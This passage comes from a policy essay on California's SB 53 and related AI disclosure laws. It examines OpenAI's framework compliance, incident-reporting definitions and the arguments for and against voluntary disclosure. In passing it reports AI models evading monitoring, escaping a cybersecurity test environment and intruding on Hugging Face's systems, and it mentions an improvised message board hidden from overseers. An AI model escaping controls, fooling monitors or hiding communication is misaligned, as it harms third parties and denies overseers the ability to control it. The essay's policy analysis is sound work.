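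The Frontier Governance Framework gives OpenAI some discretion. It says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It doesn't define separate tiers for the fourth category, harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could hardly have assigned one. But the framework also says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and that it publishes details of its assessments at launch. If OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier, SB 53 appears to require a summary of that result. If it didn't, it should be able to explain why assigning one was impracticable.

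OpenAI prominently reported that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to, which is close to one of the abilities in the middle tier. But it did not tell readers how much it thought that evidence mattered. This looks more like a failure to complete or publish a promised assessment than an attempt to conceal a dangerous ability.

### Companies that write their own rules

Both disputes concern rules that OpenAI wrote for itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." He had earlier called the alleged February breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

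A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks can penalise the more careful company. Suppose Northmoor promises ten tests in its framework and runs nine, while a competitor promises three and runs all three. Only Northmoor has broken the law, although it knows more about its model than the competitor knows about its own. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise less.

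Making promises enforceable gives a company a reason to make them vaguer, and OpenAI's framework suggests that something like this may be happening. OpenAI describes the framework as meeting the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and leaves practices that go further to its Preparedness Framework. If only the baseline document is legally binding in California, the promise at issue in February might now fall outside the law. The new framework is also cautiously worded. In it, OpenAI says it "may solicit" advice from outside experts, the kind of wording that Stelling and colleagues marked down in voluntary frameworks. Keeping two documents could have an innocent explanation, since California, the European Union and OpenAI define severe risk differently.

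The law also has no routine check on whether a company keeps its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but that adequately controlling catastrophic risk would require verified compliance. This is slightly too harsh, because large developers must also summarise test results. But the Midas Project could make its accusations only because the gaps were visible in published documents.

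The small penalty makes this weakness worse. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines laws on disclosing training data, warns that developers may rationally break a disclosure rule when obeying it would expose them to larger liabilities. A developer might likewise withhold a safety finding that would help someone sue it. A $1 million fine would be small compared with the cost of delaying a launch, although a proven violation would also damage the company's reputation and might attract further investigations.

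### Why the July intrusion fell outside the law

The state said that the intrusion at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason was not simply that the models were internal, because the act tells the Office of Emergency Services to ask whether a reported incident involved internal use. The difficulty lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

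- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

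Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so the only remaining criterion was deception. The models had got around OpenAI's controls during a test of their cybersecurity skills that wasn't meant to provoke an escape. But breaking out of an environment isn't necessarily deceiving the developer, and it's debatable whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A stricter regulator might have interpreted that criterion differently.

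Most of the definition therefore applies only after someone has been physically harmed. This suits an accident investigation better than an early warning system, since incidents in which nobody is hurt are often the most useful to learn from. Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have chosen the earlier one.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed to define such incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger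 cybersecurity protections throughout development.

This is good evidence that companies don't oppose every new duty to disclose. The proposal would bind OpenAI in future, even when a victim hadn't noticed anything. However, it would have burdened OpenAI little in this case, because the company had already gone public. It would also make competitors report similar failures, and it came when OpenAI needed to repair its reputation.

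The proposed definition is also narrow. It would cover the break-in, but perhaps not the improvised message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May. It would not cover a model that fooled its monitors without touching anyone else's systems, which is the kind of incident outsiders are least likely to discover.

### Europe, New York, Illinois and the stock market

The European Union relies more on reports to a regulator. Developers that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety framework and a report on each covered model, while the public may get only a summary. OpenAI's public summary is its Frontier Governance Framework. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

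Reporting to a regulator still depends on what the developer thinks it has to report. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI told the AI Office about the July intrusion but did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly due to the unclear scope of the European duty, which depends on the definition of a serious incident. California's law has much the same problem.

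New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Its first version would have required outside evaluations, but CSIS reports that fierce opposition led to their removal. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires independent audits from 2028. If auditors can see a company's records and not just its summaries, they could catch omitted tests that no reader of a system card would notice. No one will know how well the audits work for at least two years.

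Securities law also requires companies to disclose risks, but its purpose is to protect investors. An American company that sells shares to the public must describe the material risks to investors in its prospectus, and investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or an important omission. Anthropic took on these duties with its prospectus in October 2026. It could owe shareholders far more than any fine under SB 53, so it has a strong reason to disclose risks that could lower the value of its shares.

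But a risk can be catastrophic for people outside the company and still be hard to express as a risk to shareholders. Investors would plainly want to know the chance of another suspension like Fable 5's. They have less use for the details of a biological test, and a general warning that AI could cause serious harm may satisfy the lawyers without telling safety researchers anything new. SB 53 has the opposite emphasis and expressly excludes a fall in share value from the damage it counts. The two kinds of law therefore complement each other, but neither requires companies to publish their full test results.

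### The case for leaving disclosure to companies

*Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (Howell, 2026) argues that AI leaders should look for solutions themselves instead of leaving the problem to politicians. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) contends that the structure of frontier development weakens traditional forms of regulation. Both address more than disclosure, and someone could accept much of both arguments and still support a law like SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published Howell's article in September. A month later, it published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

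Voluntary disclosure is attractive mainly because a company can change what it reports in a day, while a legislature may need a year to change a law. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by letting each company choose and update its own tests. But the act's definition of a "critical safety incident" failed to cover a serious case within seven months. The state will review three of the act's other definitions every year from 2027, but not this one, so correcting it will probably take another bill.

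OpenAI's July announcement also came before the law's usual 15-day deadline. A company is free to disclose sooner, and the deadline matters more for findings it is slow to share, such as the warning signs from May.

The argument from expertise is that companies understand their models far better than officials do, and SB 53 is consistent with this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice, explains that the approach relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Expertise is a good reason to let a company design the tests, but a weaker reason to let it alone decide which results to publish, because the people who best understand an awkward result also know best how to present it favourably. Outsiders can do useful checks when they have access. METR,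 for example, found serious errors in Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6.

California may not yet have enough people to do that checking. *Trust but Verify* says the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. The paper's list of contributors shows the competition for this expertise. One contributor has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the paper now works at OpenAI.

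There is less evidence about compliance costs. Charnock and colleagues expect each additional report on internal models to be fairly cheap for developers that already write system cards, and suggest that companies could publish edited versions of the reports they must send to the state. But they didn't measure the staff time required. SB 53 limits the burden by accepting an ordinary system card and reserving its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Illinois's audits will cost more. For companies this large, the cost of writing reports seems unlikely to justify having no law, though revealing something to a competitor could cost them much more.

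The worry that a law will encourage box-ticking has better support. OpenAI produced a framework for regulators, then published system cards that didn't use the framework's tiers. The public may have learned very little from some of the work that went into it. The European and American laws could also encourage companies to run only the tests they have promised, a milder version of the danger that a duty to disclose will discourage testing.

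But voluntary systems produce empty paperwork too, as the chemical industry's code of conduct did. The published framework also gave the Midas Project something specific to compare with OpenAI's conduct, which a looser voluntary statement might not have done. The better answer to empty paperwork is to have someone check what companies report. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, who said after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient", wants compulsory incident reports and the power to investigate.

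The last objection is that conflicting state rules will burden companies without making anyone safer. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, writes for the Cato Institute that a patchwork of regulation is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The laws differ on deadlines, audits and whistleblowers, but CSIS found the same four elements in all nine rules and proposals it compared: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. KPMG (2026) thinks the state laws could become a national standard in practice, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too, but would still have to watch for California's 24-hour rule.

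More than three states could eventually pass such laws, so the present agreement may not last. But that is an argument for one national law, and Londono accepts that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard.

The Great American AI Act, a draft in Congress, would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and, going further than California, undergo independent assessment. It would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI published its own federal proposal in June 2026, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that such a plan could remove state laws before a federal system is working. If that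 happened, companies would again be free to decide how much to disclose until the federal system was working.
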